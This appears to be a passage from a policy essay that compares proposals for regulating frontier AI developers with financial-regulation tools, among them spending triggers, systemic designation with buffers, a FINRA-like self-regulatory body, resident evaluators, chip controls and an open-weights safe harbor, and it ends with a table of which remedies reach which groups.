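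| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Largest training run (operations) | 10^26 threshold | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $8 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Company with many small models | $2 billion | 4 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered |
| Startup with one large model | $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Missed |
| Developer that distills a stronger model | $50 million | 2 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed |
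| Hobbyist who retrains a downloaded model | $2,000 | 10^21 | Missed | Missed |

A law that applied when either test was met would cover the first three developers but still miss the last two. A foreign company could meet the spending test, but a regulator could enforce the law only if it could see the company's accounts and had some way to punish it. A big company that publishes its weights would be covered, but the people who download them would not.

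A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Crude attempts probably would be obvious. But bank groups once avoided a capital requirement by owning 79% or less of a mortgage company, so companies can sometimes exploit the threshold in a test of control.

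Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models that are well behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

### Designation and safety buffers

The U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four nonbank companies as systemically important, and all four had lost that status by October 2018. Capital buffers have lasted longer, although banks learned to shrink them by choosing favorable assumptions about risk. Mehta proposes using both designation and buffers for AI models that companies use internally.

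Under this plan, a government office would collect reports of dangerous abilities, security breaches and failed safeguards, and pass them to specialist teams with prepared responses. Laboratories whose failure could harm the whole sector would become "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face stricter requirements. An AI company cannot absorb a disaster with its owners' money, so its buffer would be extra testing, outside audits and limits on what a model may do.

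The size of the buffer depends partly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the sector, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many people and systems as the most widely used one. Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent that has about 400 users inside a company and can write to software that other systems use. The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the agent's scores are uncertain.

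| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute at risk | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The strictest tier in the example begins at 5 × 10^25. The cautious estimate decides the tier, so the company's secrecy puts the agent in the strictest one. The agent also does badly on the measures of testing and reliable behavior. The company would have to stop the agent from writing to the shared software until an outside auditor had examined it.

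Penalizing secrecy is the best idea in the plan, because it gives companies a reason to tell a regulator more. A weakness is that the plan scores autonomy relative to the leading system. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, this agent's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk would halve, though it would be no safer. Mehta prefers a scale that moves with the sector, but would also tighten controls whenever a model passed a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. Regulators would have to rely heavily on those tests when the whole sector is advancing quickly.

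Companies could also choose scores that suit them. The Basel rules address this problem with a floor, which requires a bank that uses its own risk models to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same purpose.

The plan excludes companies that refuse to comply, rogue actors and, at least at first, released products. It deliberately places few demands on small and open-source projects. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because the agencies involved have no power to demand reports. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the plan might import the "appearance of rigour" from finance and give false assurance. That objection deserves weight because Bear Stearns met the SEC's model-based capital standard until it collapsed.

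### Self-regulation on the FINRA model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers must join, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A company that spends longer on safety tests can lose customers to one that does not, and he argues that binding rules for every developer would remove this disadvantage. The body could also hire engineers at higher salaries than the government pays.

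The idea spread quickly. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published their own versions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering such a body. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order to create one has stalled.

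FINRA has had failures. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud among thousands of brokers, and the industry's own regulators did not stop him. Thomas thinks a dozen or so AI developers would be easier to watch, but each would have far more influence over its self-regulatory body than a typical broker has over FINRA. He would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the body's board.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed plan that tries to reach all four groups at the edge of current law. Membership in the proposed body begins at 10^26 operations, and the government supervisor can add companies that have arranged their affairs to stay below that threshold. Models for internal use must also pass safety tests. Foreign companies must follow the rules but cannot vote on them. Cloud companies may not offer a foreign closed model until the body has certified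 it.

The supervisor would keep a list of open-weight models that had passed its tests. A business could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on the list, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. This resembles regulating investment funds through the banks that lend to them. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get a banned model, but he expects the rules to reach most business use. Businesses account for most of the volume, but a criminal could use a model to attack a hospital without a commercial host.

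The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied in August that such a body would not stay fast or private. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. After gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and punishments in 1975. The Cato Institute also points out that the Constitution bars Congress from letting a private body shut a company out of its market without public supervision. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model would face the same problem, and each added review would slow it down.

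Cato would instead charter several specialized bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One might test hacking risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another biological risks under the health department. Federal agencies would make any decision to keep a model off the market. Cato's history is persuasive, but if evaluators compete, AI developers could choose a lenient one, as banks could choose a lenient supervisor before 2008. Cato recognizes this danger and would set a minimum federal standard to limit it.

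Others object to the industry's role. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* criticizes Hassabis's version, in which companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release and fund the testing body. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts self-regulation as one part of a larger system. Thomas's version addresses some of these concerns because membership is compulsory and the supervisor can write a rule if the industry does not.

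### Examiners inside the company

Resident examiners see a large bank's records and meet its staff throughout the year. This access did not save Washington Mutual, because senior officials did not act on what the examiners found.

AI companies have begun to admit evaluators in a similar way. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

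A METR review published on October 20 suggests what such access can add. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its risk report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. State officials who receive only a summary would probably not discover this weakness.

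These evaluators have access because the company agreed to it, and they cannot order the company to fix anything. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) sees merit in giving a government body the power to read a laboratory's safety records and require changes. He warns that such rules can become "compliance theater" if they produce mostly paperwork.

### Chips and cloud computing

Koonin's main objection applies to every remedy discussed so far. Banks accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its weights. He argues that inspectors can look for the large plants that make nuclear fuel, but that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from the outside like running a weather forecast.

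AI developers' dependence on advanced chips is the closest parallel to banks' dependence on the central bank. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier models require large-scale computing, and that governments can detect, measure and deny it to others. The table estimates how many chips are needed to finish a training run in 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The first row assumes 15 trillion training tokens.

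| Training run | Operations | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 1,800 |
| A model at the EU threshold | 10^25 | About 2,900 |
| A model at the American threshold | 10^26 | About 29,000 |

Koonin's example therefore fits a model well below the American threshold better than one at the frontier. A site with 29,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, though its owner could still lie about what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with existing hardware and in others after major investment. But closer inspection can expose secrets as well as violations. War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse, for example when a government fears what inspectors might learn.

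Chip controls may delay developers, but developers can train abroad or use distillation. Just Security doubts that restrictions can work when developers around the world are adapting published models. Cloud companies could at least check who is renting a very large cluster. Neither measure does much to control a model that someone has already downloaded and can run on modest hardware. Regulators can also learn little about how a company uses a model internally by counting chips.

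### Common international standards

The Basel agreements show that countries can adopt similar rules without a world regulator. They also show that a shared standard can spread a mistake across countries. Under Basel I, banks across Europe could reduce the capital they had to hold by buying AIG's swaps.

International agreement is harder to reach on AI than it was on finance. Paech notes that financial supervisors after 2008 at least shared the aim of stability, whereas governments disagree about what digital rules are for. He proposes that governments cooperate where their interests align and set conditions that foreign companies must meet before entering their markets. Such conditions give a government with a large market some power over foreign developers, but little over a developer that earns nothing there.

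Koonin expects countries to break any agreement that requires them to give up much, especially if AI brings military advantages. He prefers narrow agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons. Others want to prepare for broader agreements. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

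### A safe harbor for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different bargain. Leading laboratories want a safe harbor from antitrust law, meaning legal protection if they work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, companies would receive it if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

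Developers who want an open model increasingly choose a Chinese one, mainly because competition among the many hosts that run these models keeps prices low. According to the institute, independent tests have also found them far easier to manipulate than American models. The argument is that if good American models came out regularly, developers could plan around them, and more of the world's open models would have passed a safety test first.

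This resembles the case for loosening a bank rule so that business stays where regulators can see it. But a developer loses control of an open model on the day it is released, whereas a bank's loans stay on its books. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards within minutes, so an evaluation would have to test the model with its safeguards removed. The bargain would not bind Chinese developers, and it could increase the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw.

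Supporters of open models reply that foreign models will be available regardless of American law. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that someone trying to make biological weapons also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a model cannot supply. This argument is weaker for hacking, because a model can write the attack itself.

### Which remedies reach which group

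| Remedy | Smaller or low-compute developers | Users of open weights | Foreign developers | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending trigger | No | No | On paper, if they spend enough | Yes |
| Designation and buffers | Very little | No | If their governments adopt the plan | Yes |
| Supervised self-regulation | Above 10^26 operations, or by special decision | Businesses, but few individuals | Through cloud companies and resellers | Yes |
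| Resident evaluators | No | No | No | At companies that agree |
| Chip and cloud controls | Very little | Very little | Slow down large training runs | Show size, not use |
| Common standards | If the rules include them | Only before release | If their governments join | If the rules include it |
| Antitrust safe harbor | No | Tests before release | Only through competition | No |

Remedies look most promising for internal deployment, because the companies involved are few, large and easy to find. Supervisors could start there, with powers similar to those bank supervisors already have. Foreign developers are harder to reach without their own governments' help.

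These remedies have almost no effect on people who have already downloaded a capable model. Protection against misuse has to come at the point where someone tries to do harm. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence regardless of which model helped design it, and a hospital can fix its software before an attacker finds the flaw.
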